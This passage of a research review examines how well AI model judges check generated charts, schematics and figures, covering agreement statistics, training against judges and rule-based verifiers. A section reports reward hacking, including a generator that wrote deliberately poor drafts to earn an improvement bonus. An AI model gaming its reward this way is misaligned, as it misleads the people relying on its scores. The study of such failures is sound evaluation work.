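Other studies that use model judges for charts and diagrams don't ask them to judge an image. In *Beyond Single Plots*, Efat, Song and Tavanapong (2026) tested how well models answer questions about figures with several charts. The judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, only had to decide whether a model's written answer meant the same as the correct one. For example, it might have to recognise that a paragraph explaining which bars are blue gives the same answer as "blue".

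Efat and colleagues compared Claude's marking with a human's on 100 questions that seven models had answered. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.73 to 0.92, depending on which model's answers they were marking. On a larger set of questions written by people, Claude's estimate of accuracy was within 1.2 percentage points of the human estimate for seven of nine models when they had reasoned step by step.

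Claude was much less reliable at reading the charts. When it answered the human-written questions itself, people marked only 65% of its answers correct. It could still be a good marker because the answer key meant it didn't have to read the charts. Bo and colleagues also use a language model to mark open-ended answers about diagrams. One of their questions asks which category has the highest value across two sets of data. The answer in the key is "T4", so a judge can mark "T4" as correct without being able to find the highest value in the chart.

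Comparing tables is harder because there are more values to match. In *ChartNet*, Kondic, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to extract the data from charts, then had GPT-4o score each extracted table from 0 to 1, given the chart and the correct table. GPT-4o's scores correlated with a person's at 0.86 for the best model's tables, but only 0.62 for those of a weak model, LLaVA-1.6 7B.

Kondic and colleagues found that GPT-4o was slightly more lenient than people on low-quality tables, even though it had been given the right answer. It still ranked the three models they compared in the same order as people did, but the same leniency would matter more in a checker, whose purpose is to reject bad work.

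### How a high correlation can hide missed faults

A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. The Pearson correlation is

r = covariance of the two sets of scores / (standard deviation of one × standard deviation of the other)

Agreement between a model judge and people can be high even if the judge misses most of the small errors. Suppose people and a judge score 100 charts from 1 to 5, and a chart needs at least a 4 to pass.

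| Charts | Number | People's score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusable | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| One wrong value, which the judge notices | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| One wrong value, which the judge misses | 16 | 3 | 5 |
| Correct | 40 | 5 | 5 |

The correlation is 0.93, even though the judge passes 16 of the 20 charts with a wrong value. People gave those 20 charts a 3, which is also the average human score across all the charts. Those 20 therefore add nothing to the covariance, which comes entirely from the unusable charts and the correct ones. Kappa for pass or fail is also fairly high, at 0.69, because the judge correctly rejects all 40 unusable charts.

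Now suppose that the chart generator improves and stops producing unusable charts. On the remaining 60 charts, the same judge with the same scores has a correlation of 0.38 and a kappa of 0.25. The judge is as good as before, but its agreement with people is lower because the easy cases are gone.

*Text2Vis* shows signs of this effect. An unusable chart scores 1 under its rubric, but one model whose code ran only 39% of the time averaged 0.80 for chart correctness, so code that crashed and produced no chart apparently scored zero. If people also gave crashes zero, they and the judge would have agreed automatically on every crash. Among the models in the human comparison, the code failed in 28% of cases for Llama 3.1 8B, 20% for Qwen2.5 7B and 13% for GPT-4o.

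Agreement was indeed lowest for the charts drawn by GPT-4o, which were the best. When Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge, its correlation with people on chart correctness was 0.81 for its own charts, 0.87 for Llama's and 0.92 for Qwen's. With Gemini 1.5 Pro as an alternative judge, the corresponding correlations were 0.68, 0.83 and 0.93. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and GPT-4o may have judged its own charts differently from the others.

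A narrow range of scores at the bottom of the scale can lower the correlation in the same way, which may explain part of the drop to 0.62 on LLaVA's tables. It wouldn't explain why GPT-4o gave higher scores than people did.

Other studies also used charts that varied widely in quality. Tang and colleagues took equal numbers of charts with low, medium and high scores, and Chen and colleagues combined charts from a leading model with charts from two much weaker ones. Both choices make sense for a benchmark that has to rank models of very different ability. Chen and colleagues also report consistently high correlations for the stronger and weaker models separately, so the mix of models can't fully explain their result. By contrast, ChartJudgeBench includes edited charts that are right except for one detail, and even the best judges accepted many of its flawed charts.

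### Changing the judge

One model's agreement with people is weak evidence that another model will agree with them, even on the same questions. Tang and colleagues had four models answer the same kind of yes-or-no questions about their 180 charts. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.415 to 0.755, below the 0.852 between Qwen3-VL-Flash and people.

GPT-5.2 gave the same answer as Qwen3-VL-Flash on only 77.3% of the questions. If these were the same questions that people answered, this limits how well GPT-5.2 can have agreed with people. Qwen3-VL-Flash differed from the human labels on 5.9% of the questions. Even if GPT-5.2 sided with people on every one of those, its agreement with them could be no higher than

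77.3% + 5.9% = 83.2%

GPT-5.2 therefore differed from the human labels on at least one question in six. By the same calculation, Qwen3.5-Plus could have matched people on at most 83.7% of the questions. These two models agreed with each other on 89.8%, so they probably had something in common in how they answered that people and Qwen3-VL-Flash did not share. They may have been stricter about unclear features or misread the same things. A team that replaced Qwen3-VL-Flash with GPT-5.2, expecting a stronger model to be a better judge, could not assume that GPT-5.2 would also agree with people 94.1% of the time.

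The choice of judge mattered in the other studies too. In a trial on 90 annotated charts, Chen and colleagues found overall correlations with people of 0.87 for GPT-5.4, 0.83 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.75 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although Gemini was the best of the ten models at annotating charts. Even for the simpler job of comparing written answers, Efat and colleagues found that kappa for Gemini 2.0 Flash fell as low as 0.46.

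When Rahman and colleagues ran GPT-4o five times on the same samples, its verdict stayed the same in over 97% of cases. This consistency doesn't show that the verdicts were right, because a model could overlook the same wrong bar in a chart every time.

### Quality and appearance

People's opinions are a more natural standard for a chart's clarity and design than for its correctness. If most readers find a label hard to read, it is hard to read, but they can all miss a wrong value.

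A model judge can agree closely with people only if they agree with each other. In Chen and colleagues' trial, the three raters agreed slightly more about design (a reliability score of 0.90 out of 1) than about meaning (0.87). In ChartJudgeBench, by contrast, students often disagreed with the experts about visual style. The trial's raters were co-authors of the study and used a detailed rubric, so they probably had a more uniform idea of good design than ordinary readers do. The outside researchers' later scores are better evidence that GPT-5.4 can apply the rubric as other experts would.

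A program also counted overlapping text and text that ran off the edge of the image, and GPT-5.4 received these counts along with the chart. Its agreement with people on design therefore doesn't show how well it would detect such faults unaided.

To clean up a large collection of synthetic charts, Kondic and colleagues gave Pixtral Large, an open model from 2024, only the chart images and asked it to look for problems such as overlapping text, cropped labels and hidden data. It flagged an average of 36.5% of the images. People examined a sample of 3,157 charts and found that 14.9% had faults affecting readability before the filter and 5.9% afterwards.

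That is a useful reduction, but the filter was far less accurate than the favourable studies might lead one to expect. If its average rate of flagging also applies to the sample, then 1,000 charts would divide roughly as follows:

| | Filter keeps | Filter removes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable charts | 598 | 253 | 851 |
| Charts with a readability fault | 37 | 112 | 149 |
| Total | 635 | 365 | 1,000 |

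The filter misses a quarter of the faulty charts and removes 30% of the readable ones. Its kappa with people would be about 0.28. Losing readable charts mattered little to Kondic and colleagues, who could easily generate more. But if an editor used the same filter on submitted figures, people would consider about seven in ten of the figures it flagged readable.

### What a validation study should report

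The human labels have to come from people who could have detected the errors. For a chart, they need the data table and enough time to compare it with the plot. If two people label a chart without the data, their agreement doesn't show that the labels are right. Researchers can also insert known faults, as Liu and colleagues did for VisAudit, so that the labels don't depend on anyone noticing the errors.

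Studies need to report recall and specificity separately, as Tang and colleagues' figures illustrate. An accuracy of 94.1% and a kappa of 0.852 imply that the answers were split roughly 70 to 30, presumably with "yes" more common. The judge could therefore have approved anywhere from none of the features that people had marked as failures, if all its mistakes were false rejections, to about one in five, if all were false acceptances. The study doesn't report which is closer to the truth.

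A study should report specificity separately for each kind and size of fault. A judge that rejects every blank chart and half of the charts with a wrong value could have a specificity of 90% or 55%, depending on how many of the flawed charts are blank. The study should also give the share of all items that are flawed. Without it, readers can't interpret a kappa such as the near-zero one for generated circuit schematics.

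A test also needs enough subtle faults to support a conclusion. If a judge catches all *n* faults in a test, its true rate of false accepts could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. With 20 faults, it could still accept about one in seven. To show that it accepts fewer than one in a hundred, it would have to catch every fault in a test of about 300.

Finally, the study has to specify the exact model, the prompt and everything the judge received, including any reference, data table or measurements from a program, because the result applies to that combination. Someone who plans to give the judge only a screenshot needs a study in which the judge also received only a screenshot.

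## What happens when a generator is trained to satisfy a visual judge?

A generator trained to satisfy a visual judge usually gets better at what the judge measures but may not improve in other ways. In one 2026 experiment, a small model's chart scores rose almost to the maximum during training while a separate measure of quality stayed low. Rewards based on checking a chart piece by piece have done better, though often by only a few points, and most of the evidence for them comes from other model judges.

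### The training loop

In most of these studies, the generator receives an image of a chart and writes plotting code to reproduce it. A program runs the code, a reward function compares the resulting chart with the original, and training then makes the generator more likely to write high-scoring code. The judge stays fixed, unlike the judges in an earlier section that became more lenient after reinforcement learning.

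A common method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), has the generator write several programs for the same chart. The update depends on how each program's reward compares with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes a program more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose the generator draws the bakery's chart four times. Two charts are correct but have cramped labels, and two have neat labels but show 53 cakes in the third quarter instead of 35. If the judge's score depends only on the labels, the correct charts get 0.80 and the wrong ones 0.90. The average is 0.85 and the standard deviation is 0.05. The correct charts therefore get an advantage of −1 and the wrong ones +1, so training makes the generator more likely to draw the wrong charts.

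A judge's consistent mistakes do more harm than its random ones, which favour different charts each time and largely cancel out over many updates. Suppose a judge detects every kind of fault except one, which affects 2% of charts before training, so its accuracy is 98%. If training removes all the faults it can detect, every remaining fault will be one it misses, and it will accept every chart. Its accuracy before training would be a poor guide to how useful it is afterwards.

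### Image similarity

The simplest reward measures how alike two images are. An encoder turns each image into a vector, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. *Visual-ERM* (Liu, Ding et al., 2026) shows a chart that scored above 0.99 with the encoder DINO, although its vertical axis, colour bar and bubble positions were wrong. DINO learned to give similar vectors to images with the same content, even if something has moved or changed size. This helps it recognise a dog anywhere in a photograph, but moving a bubble in a chart changes the data it shows.

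Similarity still worked fairly well as a reward for charts. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B with different rewards, including TEDS, which compares a table's structure and text with a reference. The results are average benchmark scores out of 100.

| Reward | Reproducing charts | Transcribing tables |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 69.6 | 76.8 |
| DINO similarity | 76.1 | 65.3 |
| TEDS | not listed | 74.8 |
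| Visual-ERM, their own judge | 78.0 | 79.5 |

The similarity reward raised the chart score by 6.5 points but lowered the table score by 11.5, probably because a table consists mostly of exact text.

Much of the improvement on charts came from programs running successfully more often. On direct reproduction, one of the two chart tasks, the share of programs that ran rose from 82.2% to 90.8% with DINO and 92.5% with Visual-ERM. Assuming failed programs scored zero, the average score for charts that rendered rose only from 82.4 to 84.3 with DINO and 85.9 with Visual-ERM. Any reward that penalises crashes might have produced a good part of the gain.

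### Rules that inspect the code

Another option is to record what the code draws. *MM-ReCoder* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) intercepts calls to the plotting library and compares the chart's type, layout, text and colours with those of the original. This avoids misreading the image, but one of the paper's charts got full marks despite overlapping labels, because all the words were correct. The comparison also leaves out the plotted values, so the bakery chart with a bar at 53 could get full marks too.

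Tang and colleagues therefore added a model judge, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which rated each chart on six aspects, including data, style and clarity. They then varied the weights of the rewards, but kept the weight for following the required answer format at 10%.

| Weight of rules | Weight of model judge | Score by rules | Score by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 84.8 | 78.6 |
| 80% | 10% | 84.3 | 83.7 |
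| 40% | 50% | 84.2 | 85.3 |
| 0% | 90% | 78.2 | 83.8 |

Leaving out either reward lowered the matching score by five points or more, and giving the model judge a weight of just 10% recovered most of the drop. However, the rule-based score uses the same measures as the training reward, and GPT-4o does much the same job as the model judge. The table is good evidence that the generator learns what the reward measures, but weaker evidence that people would find its charts more accurate.

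### An itemised list of differences

Visual-ERM compares the original chart with the reproduction and lists the differences between them. For each one, it gives a category (structure, data, text or style), a location, a description and a severity from 1 to 3. The training reward is

reward = 1 − (total severity / highest total severity in the batch)

plus 1 if the code runs. A chart with a wrong axis scale (severity 3) and a slightly wrong colour (severity 1) has a total of 4. If the worst chart in the batch has a total of 8, the reward is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

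To build this judge, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on about 340,000 image pairs of charts, tables and vector drawings, in which GPT-5-mini had labelled the differences. On their own test, the judge's F1 score for finding differences between charts was 39.9%, compared with 3.3% before training and 38.5% for Gemini 3 Flash. If it missed as many differences as it wrongly reported, it found about 40% of the real differences, and about 60% of those it reported were wrong.

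A judge this inaccurate can still be useful in training, which only requires it to rank better attempts above worse ones more often than not. The total severity it assigned to a chart correlated at 0.61 with the total from the reference labels.

The list can also help without any training. When the original Qwen3-VL-8B revised its charts three times using Visual-ERM's feedback, its score rose from 69.6 to 77.6, almost as much as with training. When it used its own feedback instead, the score fell to 65.7.

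### Questions with known answers

A judge can also answer specific questions about the generated chart. In *CharTide*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write ten questions about each original chart: one about its type, one about layout, three about text, three about data values and two about style. Qwen3-VL-30B answered them from the original, and the researchers kept only the charts on which it got at least nine right. During training, the same model answered the questions from the generated chart. The reward was the share of correct answers, with image similarity as an optional second component.

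The next table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter generator on ChartMimic, a benchmark for reproducing charts. SigLIP and WebSSL are image encoders, and the "overall judge" scores the whole chart.

| Reward | Score by rules | Score by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 79.3 | 86.4 |
| SigLIP similarity | 79.2 | 88.7 |
| WebSSL similarity | 80.5 | 89.8 |
| Overall judge | 79.9 | 89.0 |
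| Questions | 80.4 | 89.3 |
| WebSSL and overall judge | 80.3 | 90.9 |
| WebSSL and questions | 81.7 | 91.6 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that an overall judge is unstable and that specific questions work better. Questions beat the overall judge, alone and combined with similarity, but by about 1.4 points at most. The overall judge did slightly better than SigLIP similarity, and WebSSL similarity alone did slightly better than questions alone. The best-supported finding is that adding questions to similarity works better than adding an overall judge. The average advantage across the 600 test charts was 1.41 points (p = 0.027).

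The questions can also miss errors. Three questions about data can't check every value in a chart with 20 points, although the generator isn't given the questions and so can't target only the values they check. The instructions to GPT-5 called for a tolerance of at least 5% to 10% of each value. With 10%, a bar at 38 would pass where the bakery's table has 35.

*OmniDiagram* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reward for flowcharts and other diagrams. GPT-4.1-mini writes the questions in advance, phrased so that "yes" always means the diagram is correct, and Qwen3-VL-32B answers them from the rendered diagram, with partial credit for intermediate cases. This requires no reference drawing, so it suits tasks with many valid layouts. But a judge that always answered "yes" would give top marks to any diagram that rendered. Zheng and colleagues reduce this risk by including a question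 whose correct answer is "no", such as whether the title contains a word that is absent from it.

Training with this reward raised the visual score of a 3-billion-parameter generator from 69.5 to 72.2 when it reproduced diagrams, and from 64.0 to 70.8 when it drew them from text. Again, more of the generated code ran. If these scores count failed renders as zero, the average among diagrams that rendered fell slightly for reproduced diagrams, from 78.4 to 77.6, and rose for diagrams drawn from text, from 74.0 to 78.4. Yang and colleagues got similar results with two judge models, but they didn't compare questions with any other kind of reward, so their results don't show how much the questions contributed.

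### Matching the parts of a chart

Duan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *ViCo*, avoid asking a language model for a score. Their software divides each chart into panels, finds the text with a text-recognition program and finds the bars, lines and other marks with an image-segmentation model. It then builds a graph that records which elements are above, beside or labelled by which others. The reward gives equal weight to four comparisons between the two charts:

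- **Text:** whether matching labels have the same wording and position.
- **Layout:** how many changes would turn one graph into the other.
- **Style:** whether the panels have similar visual textures.
- **Colour:** whether matching marks have the same colour.

Duan and colleagues removed one component at a time from the training of a 4-billion-parameter generator, and each time the generator did much worse on what that component covered. Without the text component, its text score was 38.2 instead of 84.5, while its layout score was slightly higher. Without the colour component, its colour score was 40.5 instead of 74.3.

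None of the four components directly measures bar height. If the bakery's third bar stood at 53 instead of 35, it would keep its label, colour and place between the second and fourth bars. The layout score might reflect the change in size, but the penalty would probably be small for such a serious error.

The researchers also compared this reward and two model judges with human ratings of 200 charts. The table shows the Spearman correlations, with "complex" meaning at least a two-by-two grid of panels.

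| Scorer | Simple charts | Complex charts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Graph reward | 0.72 | 0.46 |

### When the score rises but the charts don't improve

In *reward hacking*, a model raises its score without a matching improvement in what the score is meant to measure. The clearest example among these chart studies comes from Duan and colleagues, who replaced the graph reward with Qwen3-VL-8B as judge. The reward soon rose nearly to its maximum, while the separate evaluation score stayed flat and low. The resulting generator scored 72.3 on ChartMimic, compared with 81.5 for the one trained with the graph reward. The paper lists the model's score before reinforcement learning as 77.1 in one comparison and 72.8 in another, so training against this judge apparently didn't help or made the charts worse.

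This result may not apply to every model judge, because Qwen3-VL-8B's scores had little relation to human ratings of complex charts even before training began. Training with the larger judges in CharTide and MM-ReCoder did improve results, at least as scored by GPT-4o.

Liu and colleagues also report signs of reward hacking in their table results. When they trained with TEDS, the reward rose steadily, but the TEDS score on one benchmark increased only from 78.9 to 79.2, and a measure of text errors rose from 23.2 to 31.6. Their training curves are less convincing evidence. The text-based and similarity rewards rose quickly and levelled off while the Visual-ERM reward kept rising, but a reward can level off because there is little left to improve, and it can keep rising while a model exploits it.

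A generator can also exploit the formula that combines the scores. Tang and colleagues trained a generator to write a draft, look at the resulting chart and then revise the code. In one experiment, they added a small bonus whenever the revision scored higher than the draft. The share of charts that improved on revision rose from 3.4% to 87.5%, but mainly because the generator had learned to write very poor drafts, which were easier to improve. The average draft score fell from 81.8 to 66.7, while the final score rose only from 83.9 to 84.3.

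Detecting reward hacking requires a measure that training doesn't use. Zheng and colleagues argue that their generator wasn't exploiting the reward because the average reward per working program kept rising. But they calculated this average from the training rewards, which would also have risen if the generator had been exploiting them. The improvement in GPT-4o's scores is better evidence.

Duan and colleagues ran a more useful check by training for 2,000 steps, twice the usual length, and having GPT-4o score the charts along the way. The graph reward and GPT-4o's score rose together, though GPT-4o's score slipped from 3.6 to 3.5 after 1,500 steps, on a scale where Gemini 3 Pro scores 9.0. These results make a failure as obvious as the one with Qwen3-VL-8B unlikely.

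This result doesn't rule out subtler failures, because the independent check is itself a model judge. The test used RealChart2Code, a benchmark with many multi-panel charts, and on complex charts GPT-4o agrees with people less than the graph reward does. If GPT-4o and the graph reward overlook the same kind of fault, both scores can rise while that fault becomes more common. A better test would be to have people rate charts from the start, middle and end of the training run, with the underlying data in front of them.

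### Searching for an image that passes

The same problem can arise without training, when a system searches for an output that a judge will accept. *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps* (Sabour, Albergo and colleagues, 2025) uses image generators that gradually turn random noise into a picture. One of its prompts is for an analog clock showing exactly 4:45, which such generators often get wrong.

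At each stage, the method predicts what the finished image will look like, scores the prediction and adjusts the unfinished image to raise the score. The score can be based on a vision-language model's answer to a question about the image. The system can also generate several images at once, duplicating the promising ones and dropping the others. Sabour and colleagues report that this reliably produces precise clock times that other methods miss.

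The result depends on whether the judge can read a clock. Suppose it accepts every correct image and 5% of the wrong ones, and a system simply generates images until one passes. If 10% of the generator's images are correct, the accepted image will be correct about 69% of the time:

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 69%

If only 1% are correct, the figure falls to 17%. A method that adjusts the image to raise the score could do better if it makes correct clocks more common, or worse if it produces more clocks that the judge misreads.

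## What makes automated checking more reliable?

Automated checking is more reliable when the judge sees more than the image. In a small study of mathematics diagrams, a model agreed with people 68% of the time when both saw only the image, and 97% when both also saw the drawing code. Fixed rules can check connections, values and overlaps, which leaves less for the model to judge. Examining the image and its text in separate steps makes a judge's explanations much more accurate, though it barely changes the scores.

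### The code behind the image

*Exploring Agentic Workflows for Generating High Quality Math Visual Aids* (Malik, Khetan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that draws diagrams for school mathematics and then checks them. One model writes the diagram in TikZ code, and another writes four questions about it, two on accuracy and two on clarity, with the expected answers. A third model answers the questions, and a fourth compares its answers with the expected ones. If any answer is wrong, the system redraws the diagram.

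At first, the model that answered questions about the diagram saw only the image. It often miscounted objects and grid units and misjudged where things were. The model drawing the diagrams made mistakes on the same features, so the check was least reliable on the features that most needed checking. Counts are easier to get from the code that draws the diagram, where a loop that runs nine times draws nine triangles. The final system used both the code and the image.

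| What the model and the person saw | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Image | 68% |
| Code | 81% |
| Code and image | 97% |

In each condition, the people saw the same material as the model, so the table measures agreement rather than accuracy. A person who sees only the code can make the same mistake as the model. An earlier version with yes-or-no questions also reached 68% agreement, but its kappa was only 0.11, so chance alone would have produced about 64%. The study began as a course project, and Malik and colleagues didn't keep the sample sizes or exact model settings, so their result is weak evidence by itself. But it fits the much better-documented gain on the power utility's drawings, where models did far better with connections taken from the design file.

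Code can also mislead a judge. One diagram needed six hexagons arranged like a flower. The code drew a hexagon six times, turning it by 60 degrees around its own centre each time. A regular hexagon looks the same after such a turn, so all six landed on top of each other and the image showed only one. Clipped labels are also hard to spot from code alone, because whether a label fits depends on the font and canvas size.

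Code that runs without errors can also plot the wrong data. *Are LLMs ready to help non-expert users to make charts* (2025) tested models on official statistics. In one set of four results, the code ran every time but aggregated the data correctly only twice. For example, if the bakery's sales file has one row per order, a program that plots the rows without adding them up by quarter will run but draw the wrong chart.

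To catch this, the judge needs a reference and a question that makes it use the reference. One of Malik and colleagues' diagrams was an L-shaped polygon with the wrong side lengths. Because the model was asked only how the code positioned the labels, it described their positioning accurately but missed the wrong lengths. The question-based rewards in the previous section have the same weakness.

Access to the code also helps with repairs. *Simple Test-Time Refinement for Plot-to-Code Generation via Visual-Code Diagnostics* (2026) examined charts drawn by GPT-4o and three smaller models and found that visible faults often come from a particular part of the code. Its checker therefore reports each fault with its likely location in the code.

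### Faults that a program can measure after rendering

A program can find some layout faults without a model looking at the picture. Rendering software calculates the rectangle that each element occupies, and the program can use these rectangles to detect overlaps and clipped text. *ReDeck* (Tian, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies this to slides. After every edit, its agent receives a list of elements that overlap, overflow or run off the slide, with their coordinates. The agent doesn't receive a screenshot at this stage, because screenshots often caused it to report things that weren't there.

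A model critic reviews the whole deck between rounds of editing. It assesses what geometric checks can't determine, such as whether the slides are complete and agree with the source document. The critic has 237 possible checks but uses only three to five per round. Tian and colleagues argue that running them all would produce inconsistent complaints about minor issues, leading the agent to make conflicting edits.

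The agent can submit its work only if the slides have no more layout faults than they had at the start:

faults after editing − faults at the start ≤ 0

This prevents the total from rising, but a deck that starts with three overlaps can still end with three different ones. A final check before publication would need a stricter rule, such as allowing no overlaps.

*Do Large Language Models Understand Data Visualization Rules?* (2026) notes that rule-based chart checkers are precise, but people must write and debug each rule by hand. These checkers also need the right input. The program that Tonglet and colleagues wrote for Misviz covers six misleading designs. From the data table alone, it could detect only two of them, unevenly sized bins and items in an odd order. For the other four, it needs the labels and positions of the tick marks.

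### Checking connections before appearance

Circuits suit fixed rules because a netlist records every connection exactly. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AMSchem*, describe a system that turns the netlist of an analog or mixed-signal circuit into a readable schematic. It works in three stages:

1. A model plans the layout without coordinates, for example by placing one pair of transistors above another.
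2. The model turns the plan into symbols and wires with exact positions. A program compares the connections with the netlist and looks for short circuits, overlaps and other faults, which the system then repairs.
3. The system renders the schematic, and a vision model inspects it for problems that the rules don't cover, such as a junction that is hard to interpret. The model examines crops of the crowded or recently changed areas, along with the relevant part of the netlist.

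The system keeps a repair from the third stage only if the connections still match the netlist and the drawing passes all the other rules. Moving a wire for clarity therefore can't change the circuit unnoticed.

The next table shows the effect of adding each stage when GPT-5.5 draws 40 circuits. A valid drawing has the right connections and no wire running through an unrelated component.

| Version | Valid drawings | Wires through unrelated components, per drawing |
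|---|---|---|
| Model draws the schematic directly | 13 | 5.55 |
| With a layout plan | 13 | 1.76 |
| With rule checks and repairs | 32 | 0.90 |
| With visual inspection | 34 | 0.48 |

The rule checks produced most of the gain in valid drawings. Some of that gain is expected, because the validity test uses much the same rules as the repair stage. This overlap isn't a serious problem for connections, because comparing the drawing with the netlist shows whether they are correct.

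Visual inspection took about half of the 153,000 tokens used per circuit but made only two more drawings valid. It mainly reduced clutter. It also misses some problems. When engineers independently marked readability faults, the most productive way of choosing areas to inspect, targeting nets with many connections, covered 55% of them.

Rules alone don't produce a readable drawing. Fifteen engineers rated the schematics from 1 to 5 without knowing which method had drawn them. Weave, a program that arranges circuits by fixed rules without a language model, averaged 1.2, while AMSchem averaged 3.1 with GPT-5.5 and 4.1 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

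The model must still be able to fix the drawings that the rules reject. Going by the results for each difficulty level, AMSchem raised the number of valid drawings from 15 to 36 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only from 8 to 17 with Claude Opus 4.8.

A faithful drawing of a badly designed circuit also passes every rule, because the error is in the netlist. Shi and colleagues found that a readable schematic can help correct such errors. They took 13 circuit designs that still failed their tests after a text-only system had tried to repair them. A vision model examined AMSchem's drawing of each one and suggested corrections, and all 13 passed within four rounds. In one, a mixer, which combines two signals to produce new frequencies, the model found two transistors connected to the wrong outputs. Some of the 13 might have passed with more rounds of text-only repair.

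### Rules for a circuit with no reference

AMSchem has a netlist to compare with, but new designs often have no correct version to check against. *PCBSchemaGen* (Zou, Han and colleagues, 2026) checks such designs against general engineering rules. A language model writes code that defines a schematic for a printed circuit board, and a program then applies five layers of checks, which the table lists from most to least critical.

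| Layer | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Electrical basics | The power supply and ground are not connected to each other |
| Power safety | A driver chip connects to a power transistor through a resistor |
| Pin roles | Pins that share a net have compatible functions |
| Component patterns | A chip has the capacitors that steady its supply |
| Circuit patterns | The parts form a known arrangement, such as the one a voltage converter needs |

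The extra layers reject some designs that pass the basic electrical checks. For easy tasks, 98.3% of designs passed the basic checks and 88.1% passed all five layers. For harder tasks, the rates were 84.9% and 72.4%. The verifier also reports which pin is at fault, which made repairs much more effective. Gemma 4 31B, an open model, completed 81.3% of the tasks with this information and 60.4% when told only the category of fault.

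The program gives the same verdict every time, but some of its rules depend on a model that uses the datasheets to assign each pin one of 32 roles. In an audit of 482 pins, the model's F1 score was 91%, and corrections, some made by people, raised it to 99%.

An experienced circuit-board designer judged 300 designs without seeing the program's verdicts:

| | Designer accepts | Designer rejects |
|---|---|---|
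| Program accepts | 140 | 10 |
| Program rejects | 4 | 146 |

Kappa was 0.91, far above the near-zero values reported earlier for models judging generated hardware schematics. Zou and colleagues report a false-accept rate of 6.7%, which is the share of accepted designs that were flawed (10 out of 150). The share of flawed designs that the program accepted is a different figure, which depends on how many designs are flawed to begin with. The researchers chose equal numbers of accepted and rejected designs, whereas in use the program accepted 94% of GPT-5.4's work on the main benchmark.

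Suppose the proportions in the table hold for 1,000 of GPT-5.4's designs. The program would accept 940, about 63 of them flawed, and reject 60, about 58 of them flawed. Its specificity would be

58 / (58 + 63) = 48%

The program could miss about half of the remaining flawed designs despite a kappa of 0.91. The generator gets up to three chances to repair the faults the program detects, so many of the surviving faults are ones the program can't detect. Designs that pass still go through the standard checks in circuit-design software, which may catch some of these faults.

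### Examining the image and the text separately

When a judge sees a figure with its caption, it may report what the caption claims instead of what the figure shows. *SciFigQual-Bench* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to prevent this on 1,200 published figures from computer science papers. At least three people rated each figure from 1 to 10 on clarity, layout, agreement with the caption, agreement with the text that cites it, and risk of misleading readers (a higher score means less risk).

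SFQ-Agent calls a model three times. In the first call, the model gets the image without the caption or citing text. It scores clarity and layout, lists what is visible, and gives a range for how safe the figure is from misreading. In the second, it gets the caption and citing text without the image, and records what they imply about the figure. In the third, it compares the two reports and scores how well the figure and text agree.

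Ordinary code then combines the results. It keeps the first call's scores for clarity and layout, so persuasive text can't raise them. It also calculates the score for misleading risk, starting from the midpoint of the range the first call gives. If that range is 7 to 9, the score starts at 8 and drops to 7 if the second call found a minor problem in the text, or to 2 if it found a contradiction. But the second call judges only the wording, so if the third call finds a contradiction when it compares the reports, the code lowers the agreement scores but not the score for misleading risk.

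The next table shows how far the models' overall scores were, on average, from the mean human rating. The middle column shows results for a single call that, like SFQ-Agent, also receives text extracted from the image and simple measurements, such as blur.

| Model | Single call | Single call with extracted text | SFQ-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.448 | 0.436 | 0.418 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.443 | not tested | 0.424 |
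| GLM-4.6V | 0.662 | 0.618 | 0.574 |

The gains are small, and SFQ-Agent uses three calls instead of one. Published figures are mostly good, so giving every figure the average score of 8.13 would produce an error of only 0.565, which is lower than GLM-4.6V's error with any method.

The explanations improved much more. Deng and colleagues split GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations for 100 of the figures into claims, 300 for each method. With a single call, 98 of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the figure or its text. With SFQ-Agent, 14 were unsupported and none were contradicted. One figure's caption mentioned "evaluation metric scores", but the figure was a flowchart without any numbers. The single-call explanation described the figure as showing metric scores, while the SFQ-Agent explanation noted the mismatch.

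This doesn't show how many faults SFQ-Agent misses, because an accurate explanation can still leave out the most important problem. The human ratings can't fully show that either. In one paper, the text referred to panel (c) for data that was in panel (e), but the three raters still gave the figure 9, 8 and 9 for agreement with the text.

The two reports are useful because they come from different evidence. Repeating the same check adds less, since a majority vote also reinforces any mistake the judge usually makes. *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (2026) shows a similar problem with tests that edit a figure and check whether the model's answers stay consistent. If a model reads every value 10% too high and an edit doubles all the values, its readings double as well, so they are consistent but still wrong.

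### A plan for checking one line chart

Suppose the bakery now has two shops, and an AI agent draws a line chart of their monthly sales over a year. The caption reads, "The new shop overtook the old one in August." The checker has the order file, the plotting code, the rendered image, the caption and a one-line description of the chart the owner asked for. The description matters because a title or chart type can be wrong without contradicting the data.

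| Evidence | Check | Fault it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code | Recalculate the 24 monthly totals and compare them with the plotted values | Wrong totals, swapped or missing series |
| Data and code | Check that tick values rise in equal steps and that the axis includes every total | Uneven or inverted axis, cut-off line |
| Data and code | Match each legend entry's colour with its line | Swapped legend |
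| Data and code | Find the first month in which the new shop sold more | Wrong month in the caption |
| Rendered image | Use the elements' positions to find overlaps and clipping | Label off the edge, legend over a line |
| Rendered image | Ask a model whether the lines and labels are easy to tell apart | Similar colours, crowded labels |
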